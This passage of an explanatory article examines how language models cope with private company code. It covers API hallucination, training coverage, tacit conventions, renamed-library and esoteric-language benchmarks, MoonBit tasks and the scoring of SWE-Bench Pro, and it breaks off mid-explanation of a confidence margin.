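# Language models on private, domain-specific codebases

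## What a model knows and does not know about a company's own code

A large language model is a neural network that writes text, including code, by predicting one small piece at a time. Software developers use these models to complete lines, write functions and make whole changes to existing programs. The models learned programming mainly from public code, but much of the world's software is private. Private code here means the source code, libraries and documentation that companies and research groups keep inside the organisation and that do not appear in public training data. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), the code-hosting site's yearly report, counted 81.5% of the year's contributions in private repositories, although 63% of all repositories were public. The 81.5% figure does not measure how unusual private code is, because a private repository may hold an ordinary web application.

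### How a model learns code

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, runs over a very large collection of text and code. Software cuts this material into tokens, which are short strings such as `get` or `())`. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. Over a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, training pushes up the product

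P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A function that occurs thousands of times in the training data leaves a strong pattern in the model's weights, not an entry in a table that the model can look up later. If a function never occurs in the data, the weights hold no pattern for it, but the model still has to output a token, and the most likely one comes from code that looks similar.

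Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, traced one such error token by token. CodeLlama-7B had to complete a call to `willReact()`, a method of the class `Reaction` in a Java project. It produced `getReact()` from the pieces `get`, `Re` and `act`. Each piece was likely because many methods in public Java code begin with `get`, but the project had no method called `getReact()`. Researchers call this an API hallucination, where an API is the set of functions and types through which one piece of code uses another. On a Huawei project, Chen and colleagues tested four models on 100 calls to third-party libraries and 100 calls to the project's own functions. On average, the models got 12.75% of the third-party calls wrong and 85.25% of the project's own. All four were small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, and newer ones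 have long surpassed them, so the difference between the two error rates is more useful than the rates themselves.

### Training coverage as a matter of degree

Training sets lack private code because they are built from public sources. Companies keep libraries internal for reasons of security and functionality, according to *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2022). An internal API, one that exists only inside a single organisation, therefore has no usage examples on any public site. A company can have an enormous amount of such code. Google's main repository runs to billions of lines, according to *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026).

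Training coverage, the amount of material about a given library, language or codebase that a model saw in training, varies widely even among public libraries, and complete absence is the extreme case. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured the effect of coverage on 622 small tasks, each of which required one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. They counted how often each function occurred in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code, and accepted a call as valid if its arguments fitted the function's signature (its name and list of parameters). The May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote valid calls in 93.66% of tasks for functions with more than 100 occurrences, 78.67% for those with 11 to 100, and 38.58% for those with ten or fewer. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's training data, so the counts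 only approximate how often that model saw each function. StarCoder2-15B did train on The Stack v2, and its rate fell from 88.78% to 24.72% over the same range.

Models also know some parts of popular libraries less well than others. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (*LibEvoBench*, June 2026) tested models on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They compared functions that had stayed the same across all versions with functions that had appeared, changed or disappeared. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 points out of 100 on the stable functions and 86.1 on the changing ones; Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was widest for the latest versions, and adding the version number to the prompt did not help. The models answered in one step, without tools or extended reasoning. When the researchers repeated the PyTorch part on three models with extended reasoning, scores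 rose, but the gap still widened from release to release.

A model's knowledge cutoff, the date when collection of its training data stopped, is a poor guide to what it has learned. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined which library versions models choose when they have to name one, and found that the median choice was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B had the most recent cutoff, January 2026, but its median choice dated from June 2023. The likely explanation is that a version that has been out for years appears in far more documentation and dependency files than one from last month. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) kept test tasks on functions that predate a model's cutoff because the model still had trouble with some of them.

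A model's training data contains neither libraries released after its cutoff nor libraries that were never published, so researchers often use new public libraries as substitutes for private ones. Later models will have been trained on those public libraries, but a private library remains absent from training data as long as its owner keeps it in-house. A company's code consists largely of standard Python or Java and calls to public libraries, which models handle well. They have trouble where that code uses internal names.

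### Four kinds of missing knowledge

In an invented example, a wholesaler sells food in several countries at prices that change daily, and its developers look up prices with an internal library called `pricing`. A developer asks a model for code that prices an order. The first line below is a plausible guess based on public code, and the last three are what the company needs.

```python
price = pricing.get_price(item, order.placed_at.date())

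calendar = load_calendar(order.market)
day = calendar.trade_day(order.placed_at)
price = pricing.price_on(item, day)
```

**Names and signatures.** The function is `price_on`, and its second argument must be a `TradeDay`, which represents a trading day in a particular market, not Python's ordinary date type. Both facts appear within a few lines of the library's source file. Mistakes here also tend to show up quickly, because calling a nonexistent function stops the program.

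**How the functions are used together**

The signature of `price_on` shows that it needs a `TradeDay`, but not where to get one. `TradeDay(2026, 12, 5)` would run, but because it doesn't specify a market, the library would use the head office's calendar and give foreign orders the wrong price on every holiday the two countries do not share. The correct `TradeDay` comes from the calendar of the order's own market. This usage appears in the code that calls the library, not in the library's definitions.

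Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar, real failure in *To See is Not to Master*. The task required a program to convert its input with one function from the array library ndonnx, then multiply it using another. The prompt described both functions, including the rule that at least one input must already have the library's own array type. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, wrote a program that skipped the conversion and stopped with a type error.

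**Conventions.** Every team at the wholesaler prices an order by the time the customer placed it, never by the current time, though Python accepts either. Someone who reads twenty existing callers will notice the pattern but cannot tell from the code alone whether it is a rule or a habit. A developer may have written the rule down in a contributor guide or in one of the guidance files that many teams now keep for AI tools. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists rules and conventions first among the contents of such files. Often, though, nobody has written the rule down. GitHub found contributor guides in only 5.5% of public repositories and did not count private ones.

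*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which otherwise sound code failed because it did not follow two unwritten conventions. DeepSeek-V3.2 had to write a function that sets up an engine for answering questions from a collection of documents. It had the source code of everything the function depended on, and its code ran without error but passed none of the tests. The project wraps each user's query in a fixed template before turning it into a numerical vector, and the document passages need the same template so that the two sets of vectors match. The project also expects the function to register its language model with a shared router, because other components look there and silently use a default model if they find nothing. The generated code omitted both the template and the registration.

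Jiang and colleagues call such knowledge tacit and argue that it is hard to obtain from anything in the repository. That is slightly too strong here, because both halves of each convention are in the code. The query side applies the template, and the other components consult the router. But no file states that the halves belong together, so a reader has to look at distant parts of the project at once to work that out.

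**Reasons behind past decisions.** The wholesaler used to bill at delivery-day prices. After losing a dispute with a large customer over this, it agreed to honour the price at the time of the order. Its developers then considered saving the price in each order but rejected the idea because the accounting system recalculates every invoice from the library. None of this is in the source code, so a model asked to speed up invoicing could easily propose saving the price and find nothing in the code against it.

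*Lore* (2026) calls this loss the "Decision Shadow". A commit, the unit in which developers record a change, preserves the changed lines but usually not the problem, the alternatives or the reasons for rejecting them. Some organisations keep more. The material that Kini and colleagues gathered at Google includes design documents and code review discussions, where engineers argue about reasons. Elsewhere the only record is a colleague's memory. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI tools for software engineering, described having to ask the original developer why the code looked as it did, and added that "the model has no way to ask".

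It is hard to say how common each kind is. Jiang and colleagues had two engineers sort 75 pieces of tacit knowledge that their system had extracted from several projects. Business rules made up 34.7%, patterns of API use 24.0%, unstated interface requirements 22.7% and error-handling conventions 14.7%. The rest were mostly matters of style. The system finds these items by having a model rewrite existing functions and comparing the results with the originals. This method would rarely find reasons behind the code that don't affect how the program behaves, so the figures don't measure how much of that knowledge is missing.

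The four kinds also differ in how easy their errors are to notice. A wrong function name produces an error message. A wrong calendar produces a wrong price on a few days a year, and a forgotten promise to a customer may not be discovered until there is a court case. This matters because models usually look something up when there is a sign of trouble. In the document-engine case, Jiang and colleagues found no step at which the model searched for either convention. Some teams in the practitioner study had set up their tools to pause and consult a developer when required knowledge was missing, but this safeguard works only if the tool detects the gap.

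### Ways to supply what is missing

A model can use knowledge from its weights and from its context, which is all the text it can see while it answers. Most remedies change the context. An in-context example is existing code that shows how something is done, such as two or three functions that call `price_on`. Documentation describes the functions, including their parameters and rules. Retrieval means searching a codebase or its documentation and adding the results to the context, so nobody has to pick the material by hand. A coding agent is a model that searches files, edits them and runs commands over many steps. It could open `pricing`, read the callers, try a call and correct it after an error.

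Further training, usually fine-tuning, changes the weights instead. Fine-tuning trains a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as the wholesaler's own repository. None of these methods can give the model information about the settlement with the customer unless somebody writes it down first.

In *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) advised choosing popular, stable libraries and pasting recent examples into the prompt for anything else. A year later, in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, Willison (2026) reported that coding agents work "just fine" in codebases whose libraries are too private or too new for the training data, because they read existing examples and test their own output. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measured comparison. However, the agent that Jiang and colleagues tested in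 2026, again with DeepSeek-V3.2, solved only 19.1% of tasks in specialised codebases, and roughly 23% when given the source code of every function it needed.

### How researchers score the results

Most tests of generated code run it against a set of automatic checks. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes all the tests. Generating exactly k solutions and looking would give a noisy answer. The standard method generates a larger number n, counts the c correct ones, and calculates how often a random selection of k from the n would include at least one of them:

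pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only wrong solutions. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to the pricing task and three pass. For k = 1, the fraction is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to choose five wrong solutions and 252 ways to choose any five, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. When fewer than k solutions are wrong, every selection contains a correct one and the value is 1. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Zan and colleagues generated 200 solutions per problem and reported pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100.

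The same model scores 0.30 or 0.92 depending on k, and the higher score is only useful to someone who can tell which of the five solutions is right. Good tests make that easy, but when no test covers a convention, it takes a person who knows the codebase, and pass@1 is then closer to what a developer will experience. A pass also doesn't prove that the model can use the library. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models solved some of their problems by writing equivalent code from scratch, without calling the library.

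The usual measure for coding agents is the resolve rate, the share of repository tasks in which the agent's change passes all the required tests. A change that passes only some of them counts as a failure. The agent that scored 19.1% passed an average of 45% of the tests in each task, which means much of its failed work was partly right.

Any of these scores can be misleading if the benchmark's code or solutions were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The model may then reproduce an answer it has seen, which reveals little about how it handles code it has not seen. Outsiders can rarely check for this directly because the leading developers do not release their training data. Cipollone and colleagues took their code-completion tasks from public repositories and had to rely on indirect evidence against contamination. For example, they argued that memorised answers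 should score equally well for every library version, but the scores fell for newer ones. They concede that this does not rule contamination out. Jain and colleagues wrote new tasks for their benchmark to avoid the problem, although the cloud libraries were still public.

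## Tests with renamed libraries and little-used languages

Few outside researchers can work with a company's real code, and code that a company publishes as a test stops being private. Many studies therefore test models on code made or chosen to be unfamiliar. Some change the names in a popular library, and others use a programming language with little public code. In both cases the researchers control what the model doesn't know, which makes the results easier to interpret than those from a real company. But these tests reproduce only part of what a model wouldn't know about a real company's code.

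### Pandas under another name

In 2022 Zan and colleagues made two test libraries by renaming public ones, and used them in the benchmarks MonkeyEval and BeatNumEval. They started from PandasEval and NumpyEval, which each have 101 small problems for a popular Python library, pandas for tables of data and NumPy for arrays of numbers. They replaced the library-specific names in the problems by hand. `pandas` became `monkey`, its main type `DataFrame` became `KnowledgeFrame`, and its function `isin` became `iscontain`, while NumPy became `beatnum`. They also reworded the documentation so that a model could not recognise it.

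The table shows both versions of an invented task, which is to add up a wholesaler's sales by market. The new names are the ones the researchers used.

| Step | With pandas | With monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Import the library | `import pandas as pd` | `import monkey as mk` |
| Put the orders in a table | `df = pd.DataFrame(orders)` | `kf = mk.KnowledgeFrame(orders)` |
| Keep orders from some markets | `df = df[df["market"].isin(markets)]` | `kf = kf[kf["market"].iscontain(markets)]` |
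| Remove incomplete rows | `df = df.dropna()` | `kf = kf.sipna()` |
| Add up the sales per market | `df.groupby("market").sum()` | `kf.grouper("market").total_sum()` |

Both programs perform the same steps in the same order and would have to pass the same tests. A developer who knows pandas could write the second one from a list of the new names. A language model has learned from public code that `groupby` often follows the name of a table, but it has never seen `grouper` there. If the model scores lower with the new names, the names are the cause, because the task has not changed.

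A third benchmark, TorchDataEval, uses a real library. TorchData prepares data for machine-learning models, and it came out too late to be in the tested models' training data. The researchers wrote 50 problems based on the examples in its documentation and kept them easy. Of these problems, 60% need one function from the library, 30% need two, and the rest need more.

Codex 12B, a code model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, scored 18.88% pass@1 on PandasEval and 1.47% on MonkeyEval. It saw no documentation in either case, so it could not have known that `isin` was now `iscontain`, and a human programmer would have failed too. The drop shows how much Codex's skill with pandas depended on knowing the names, but not how well Codex could use a new library after reading about it. CodeGen 350M, a small open model, fell from 14.24% to 0.95% under the same conditions. Its score fell less when NumPy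 became BeatNum, from 19.31% to 5.15%. Some of those problems need only array arithmetic, such as `a[:, None] + b*2`, which contains no function name to replace.

The researchers then added documentation to the prompt. In the most favourable setting, the prompt gave the name, signature and a one-sentence description of exactly the functions in the reference solution. Codex's score rose from 7.16% to 25.03% on TorchDataEval, but only from 1.47% to 3.58% on MonkeyEval. The small gain on MonkeyEval would be surprising if names were the only obstacle, because the documentation supplied them. TorchDataEval's problems are easier, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The old pandas names may also have remained more probable than the new ones, even with the new ones in the prompt.

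### Finding the right documentation and learning to use it

In practice, a model isn't given the exact list of functions it will need, so Zan and colleagues proposed a system in which a retriever searches the library's documentation and a coder writes the program using what the retriever finds. They had no private code to train on, so they trained both parts on public libraries and tested whether the skill carried over to private ones.

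For the retriever, they collected the documentation of 31 popular Python libraries and 4.54 million public Python files that call them. They cut the files into blocks, such as single functions, and took two things from each block: the text describing its purpose and the library functions it calls. Each description with one of its functions made a correct pair. For every correct pair they added eight wrong ones, using random functions from the same library. Two copies of BERT, an older language model, then turned the description p and the function's documentation a into lists of 768 numbers. The score of a pair is the sum of the products of matching numbers:

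score(p, a) = E₁(p) · E₂(a).

Training raised the scores of correct pairs and lowered those of the others. With a private library, the system calculates the numbers for every function once, in advance. For a new problem, it only has to calculate E₁(p) and return the functions with the highest scores. A programmer can also choose from the top five.

The coder receives the problem with the retrieved entries placed above it. Any code model can fill this role, but the researchers also trained one for it, called CodeGenAPI. They trained CodeGen 350M further on the public files, after inserting the matching documentation entries above each block of code. They shuffled the entries and added wrong ones at a rate of 5%, because the retriever also makes mistakes. The table gives pass@1 in percent for CodeGenAPI and for two models without this training.

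| Model | TorchDataEval, no documentation | Two retrieved entries | Exact entries | MonkeyEval, no documentation | Two retrieved entries | Exact entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 6.72 | 7.52 | 9.84 | 0.95 | 2.46 | 2.14 |
| CodeGenAPI 350M | 7.19 | 10.41 | 20.23 | 1.19 | 3.41 | 4.59 |
| Codex 12B | 7.16 | 17.98 | 25.03 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 3.58 |

On TorchDataEval, the further training doubled the small model's score with exact entries and brought it close to Codex, which has more than thirty times as many parameters. All three models scored lower on this benchmark with retrieved entries than with exact ones, so imperfect retrieval was also limiting their scores. On MonkeyEval, no model reached 5%. On BeatNumEval, CodeGenAPI did slightly worse than plain CodeGen with two retrieved entries (5.90% against 6.65%), because training on function calls doesn't help with array arithmetic.

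A year later, *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the work with 17 models and larger versions of CodeGenAPI. Given the exact documentation entries, the 6-billion-parameter version scored 45.23% on TorchDataEval, against 24.72% for CodeGen at the same size. A later version of Codex, code-davinci-002, rose from 8.08% without documentation to 44.10% with it. It also used documentation much better on MonkeyEval than the earlier Codex had, rising from 3.40% to 19.16% with both descriptions and usage examples. Stronger models generally gained more from the same documentation.

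The 2023 experiments also compared the parts of a documentation entry. With CodeGen 350M on TorchDataEval, usage examples raised pass@1 from 4.40% to 13.12%, while the name, signature and description together raised it only to 7.22%. Detailed parameter lists and lists of related functions lowered it slightly. Code-davinci-002 scored higher with descriptions (44.10%) than with examples (38.18%). A capable model may need only the description when a problem takes one or two calls.

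That changed with a fourth benchmark, TorchDataComplexEval, for which the researchers adapted 50 harder problems from real projects on GitHub. Many of these problems call more than ten TorchData functions. Code-davinci-002 scored 9.02% with exact descriptions, 12.62% with examples and 15.80% with both. Even when people chose from the retriever's suggestions, their selection included every necessary function for only about 5% of the problems. A much better result was hardly possible, because the interface offered five functions at a time. When models failed despite exact documentation, the weaker ones mostly did not call the function at all, while the stronger ones called it incorrectly.

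The effect of renaming is clearest in CodeGen 2B, one of the smaller models in the 2023 work. Without documentation, it scored 37% on PandasEval but only 4.65% on MonkeyEval. Exact documentation entries for the new names raised its MonkeyEval score only to 7.23%. When the researchers gave it correct entries for pandas itself, which it had already learned in training, its score fell from 37% to 32%.

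### Familiar names with a new meaning

A different kind of test shows how strongly learned patterns can compete with the prompt. Python allows a program to exchange the names of two built-in functions, such as `len`, which returns a length, and `print`:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

If a Python program swaps the names `len` and `print`, then `len` prints and `print` returns a length, so the correct way to print the length of `x` becomes `len(print(x))`. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put a swap like this above each of 1,000 functions from public Python repositories. They then compared the probability that a model gave to the original body, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to the corrected body.

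Every model they tested, including versions of GPT-3 and CodeGen, always gave the wrong body the higher probability. In two model families, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, the larger models favoured the wrong version more strongly than the smaller ones. The researchers could not get these probabilities from chat models, so they showed each model both versions and asked which was correct. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, but two Anthropic models were right in 10–18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in fewer than 4%.

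The swap was stated directly above the code, so the models had the information they needed. This makes it more plausible that habits learned from pandas also interfered in MonkeyEval, although the two experiments differ. A company runs into the same problem when an internal function has a common name but behaves differently from the standard one, such as a `round` in the pricing library that always rounds down. However, swapping `len` and `print` is far stranger than anything a sensible team would do, and all of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The experiment is therefore better evidence that familiar names can mislead a model than of how often they would mislead a current one.

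### What renaming leaves unchanged

A renamed version of pandas still has tables with named columns, chained functions and the same rules about missing values. A model that recognises pandas can use what it has learned about the library and only needs the new names. A real internal library, however, may be built around an idea with no public equivalent, such as the wholesaler's `TradeDay`.

*Learning from Execution* (2026) lists what using a private library requires beyond knowing which functions exist: each function's constraints, how functions work together, and a strategy for the whole task. MonkeyEval measures none of these separately, since the constraints and combinations are the well-known ones from pandas. Its libraries are also small. Zan and colleagues counted fewer than 200 functions in each of the three they tested and expected retrieval to get harder as that number grows. The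 benchmark is easier than company code in these ways, but it may be harder in another, because an internal library does not normally imitate a famous one with slightly different words.

TorchDataEval avoids the familiar design, but none of these benchmarks still reliably tests unseen code, because TorchData, the MonkeyEval problems and the list of replaced words have all been public since 2022. Zhang and colleagues, who reported the ndonnx failure described in the previous section, consider benchmarks on long-public libraries unreliable for today's models and built NumbaEval and NdonnxEval from newer libraries. Renaming pandas again with new words would also produce unseen names, but the library's design would still be familiar.

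### Languages with little public code

Some organisations also have their own domain-specific languages, which are small languages made for one kind of task, such as writing pricing rules or describing a factory's machines. If a model wasn't trained on such a language, the grammar is unfamiliar as well as the names. Public languages that few people use are the closest available substitute for these private ones.

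FORM is a domain-specific language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), no model wrote a valid FORM program on the Instruct-100 benchmark without documentation, including the largest, GLM-5.2, which has 756 billion parameters. A second benchmark gave the same result. On a third, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of the tasks without documentation and DeepSeek-V4 Flash completed 37.5%. The problems in the third benchmark resemble symbolic programming in other languages, while the first two depend on FORM's own idioms. The third also scores answers against a rubric, so more lenient marking may explain part of the difference. Still, models can handle parts of a language they barely know if those parts resemble public code.

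Esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles, are much less familiar. Hardly anyone uses them for real work. Brainfuck programs use eight one-character commands to move along a tape of numbers and change them. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid that the computer can read in several directions. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play.

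In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and tested five models on them in these four languages and a fifth, Unlambda. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests for its problem. The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2% under any of five prompting methods, and every solved problem came from the easiest group of 20. The prompts included the language's full documentation, and adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

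Examples do help in some unfamiliar languages. Sharma and Chopra mention an earlier study in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a very terse relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. They argue that a model can connect Pyth to the Python it already knows, but has nothing comparable for a language like Befunge-98. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, also made different kinds of errors in different languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which have somewhat more public code or a simpler notation, most of its programs were syntactically valid, and many ran but gave wrong answers. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its attempts failed before running.

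### The same languages with a coding agent

Sharma and Chopra concluded that the bottleneck was unfamiliarity with the language, not the method of revising an answer. Three months later, their group obtained a very different result. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six coding agents the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent could edit files, run its programs without limit, and submit each solution to hidden tests up to three times. It worked through all 80 problems in one session and kept its files between problems.

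The table shows GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting in both studies. Scores are percentages of the 80 problems. The second column counts public GitHub repositories tagged with the language's name, of which Python has 684,596.

| Language | Public repositories | Documentation only | With three examples | Up to five rounds of interpreter feedback | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
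| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 100 |

The model's weights were the same, so training coverage cannot explain the improvement. Several things changed at once, including the number of test runs, the stored files and the freedom to write other programs. That freedom mattered a great deal in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. The strongest agents often stopped writing Brainfuck directly and wrote Python programs that produced it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each position on the tape and reuse working pieces instead of keeping track of every position itself, as it had to in raw Brainfuck.

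When Sharma and colleagues prohibited such generators, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 of 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the advantage came from working in a familiar language rather than from Python itself. Both reduced scores are still far higher than GPT-5.4's in March, which suggests that unlimited testing also helped.

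Weaker agents did not find this method by themselves, and a written explanation of it hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the explanation. It solved 64 after the researchers gave it a small library of Python functions for building generators. The library contained no solutions to the test problems. With it, GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. A company with an in-house language could try giving its agent a well-tested Python library that generates code in that language. However, the test problems were short and similar enough for one set of helper functions to serve many of them, which may not be true of a company's tasks.

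The six agents scored within 6.6 percentage points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real problems from public Python projects, but their averages in the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4. Ordinary benchmark scores would have been a poor guide to choosing an agent for an unusual language.

These languages are not a close match for an in-house one. Their inventors made them difficult on purpose, whereas a company designs its language to make some task easier. But they are also public, with complete rules and a free interpreter, and Sharma and colleagues concede that models may have seen some of this material. An agent working in an in-house language needs similar documentation and a way to run code. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tested an agent that reads documentation and runs code in Cangjie, a recent general-purpose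 language. The agent did better than fine-tuning and retrieval, but it relied on well-organised documentation and a working way to run programs. A company whose language has an outdated manual, or whose programs run only on a production machine, would not get the same benefit.

### Whole programs in MoonBit

MoonBit is a more ordinary, general-purpose language than any of these, but it is so new that little public code exists in it. For this reason, *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) uses it to test whether agents can build complete programs from written specifications. The benchmark's 22 tasks include a CSV file reader, a web page parser and an interpreter for the language Lua. Each requires roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code, which the researchers estimate would take an experienced developer weeks or months to write.

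An agent starts with the official specification, a description of the task and a fixed list of the functions and types that the program must offer. It also has 10% of the tests. It writes the program, runs these tests, and submits the result to the hidden ones, as many times as it needs. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. Four agents attempted all the tasks:

| Model | Easy (6 tasks) | Medium (8) | Hard (8) | Total (22) |
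|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 (86.4%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 (77.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 (68.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 (45.5%) |

Six other models tried only the easy tasks, and none solved more than two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none, although its programs passed 76.1% of the tests on average.

Many of the failures were narrow. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a solver for logic problems that passed 4,295 of 4,312 tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed one test out of 345 for YAML, a format for configuration files. Other failures were complete, such as Claude Opus 4.6's Python interpreter, which ran to nearly 17,000 lines and passed no tests. No agent finished the JavaScript interpreter. After 42 hours, GPT-5.2-Codex had written more than 33,000 lines, which passed 604 of 618 tests when the researchers stopped to score them. GPT-5.3-Codex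 gave up after 45 minutes, when its version passed 108 tests.

On the hard tasks, the agents read code more often than they wrote it. Reading made up 41.4% of GPT-5.3-Codex's recorded actions and 64.6% of GPT-5.2-Codex's, while writing made up about 21% for each. Most of the code they read was their own, written earlier in the session. The action categories are rough, but the pattern suggests that keeping a growing program consistent was a bigger problem than writing MoonBit code.

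The results on the easy tasks support the same conclusion. All four agents solved every one of them, in less than an hour on average, so a lack of public MoonBit code did not stop them from writing correct programs. The language helped them considerably, because its compiler is fast and reports many mistakes, such as a forgotten case or a wrong type, before the program runs. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage of MoonBit for coding agents, and the MoonBit project hosts their benchmark. They did not run the same tasks in Python or another common language, so their results don't show how many of the failures on harder tasks were due to the language.

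The tasks were familiar. CSV, HTML and Lua have detailed public standards and many public implementations in other languages, which a model can draw on while it writes MoonBit. The wholesaler's developers work in ordinary Python, but no public standard describes how the company prices an order on a foreign holiday.

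## SWE-Bench Pro and the private code of 18 startups

Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, bought the codebases of 18 startups and made 276 tasks from them. The code and the tasks remain private, but Scale publishes the scores. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes the full benchmark, which combines these tasks with a much larger number from open-source projects. Since the benchmark launched in September 2025, agents have scored lower on the startups' code than on the open-source code. Scale concluded that agents have trouble with code they have not seen, but the scores are also consistent with several other explanations.

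| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects with copyleft licences | Tasks and scores are public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other projects with such licences | Tasks are private, no published scores |
| Private | 276 | 18 | Startups | Tasks are private, scores are public |

A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, lets anyone reuse code but requires them to release derived programs under the same terms. Deng and colleagues chose projects with such licences because they expected AI developers to keep that code out of training data for legal reasons.

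### How a commit becomes a task

SWE-Bench Pro builds its tasks from pairs of consecutive commits in each project's history in which the later one fixed a bug or added a feature. The agent starts from the earlier commit. The later one supplies the tests, which the agent does not see, and the reference solution. Some tests fail before the change and pass after it. Others pass both times and catch changes that break something else. The agent's code must pass both kinds.

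Deng and colleagues left out changes of ten lines or fewer, and the remaining reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. In SWE-Bench Verified, the older and more popular benchmark, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. For SWE-Bench Pro, engineers built a working environment for each project, ran the reference solution several times to find unstable tests, and removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task.

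Commit messages rarely explain a change well enough for an outsider, so people wrote new instructions for the agent. A problem statement describes what is wrong or missing, and a list of requirements specifies the behaviour the tests check. If the tests call new functions, an interface section gives their names and signatures.

One public task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The agent has to add Google Books as a source of information about books that Amazon does not cover. The requirements name the variable that must contain the new source and the file that defines it. They give the exact internal URL for adding a book to the import queue. If Google returns more than one result for a book number, the program must log a warning and skip the book. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a competing benchmark, presents this task as an example of over-specified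 instructions, with 6,008 characters and about 39 names from the code.

A developer at the wholesaler would more likely write a single sentence. In the style of SWE-Bench Pro, the same request would include the name `price_on`, the fact that it needs a `TradeDay`, and probably also that the price depends on when the customer placed the order. The prompt therefore already contains much of the knowledge that a model lacks about private code. The remaining work is mostly finding the right places in an unknown codebase and changing them consistently.

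When Deng and colleagues gave agents only the problem statement for the public tasks, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Missing knowledge accounts for only part of the drop, because the tests require particular names and a correct solution that uses other names also fails.

### Scores at launch

The first agents ran in SWE-Agent, an open-source harness with tools for searching, editing and running code. Each run could last at most 50 turns, where a turn is one action and its result. On the public tasks, a run also ended once it had cost $2. The table gives resolve rates in percent.

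| Model | Public | Private | Gap | 95% margin of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 | ±5.4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 | ±5.3 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 23.3 | 14.9 | 8.4 | ±5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 | ±4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | ±4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 | ±2.7 |

The margins reflect the luck of the draw. Had Scale picked 276 other tasks from the same companies, every score would have come out slightly different. For a resolve rate p on n tasks, 95% of such differences lie within a margin of about

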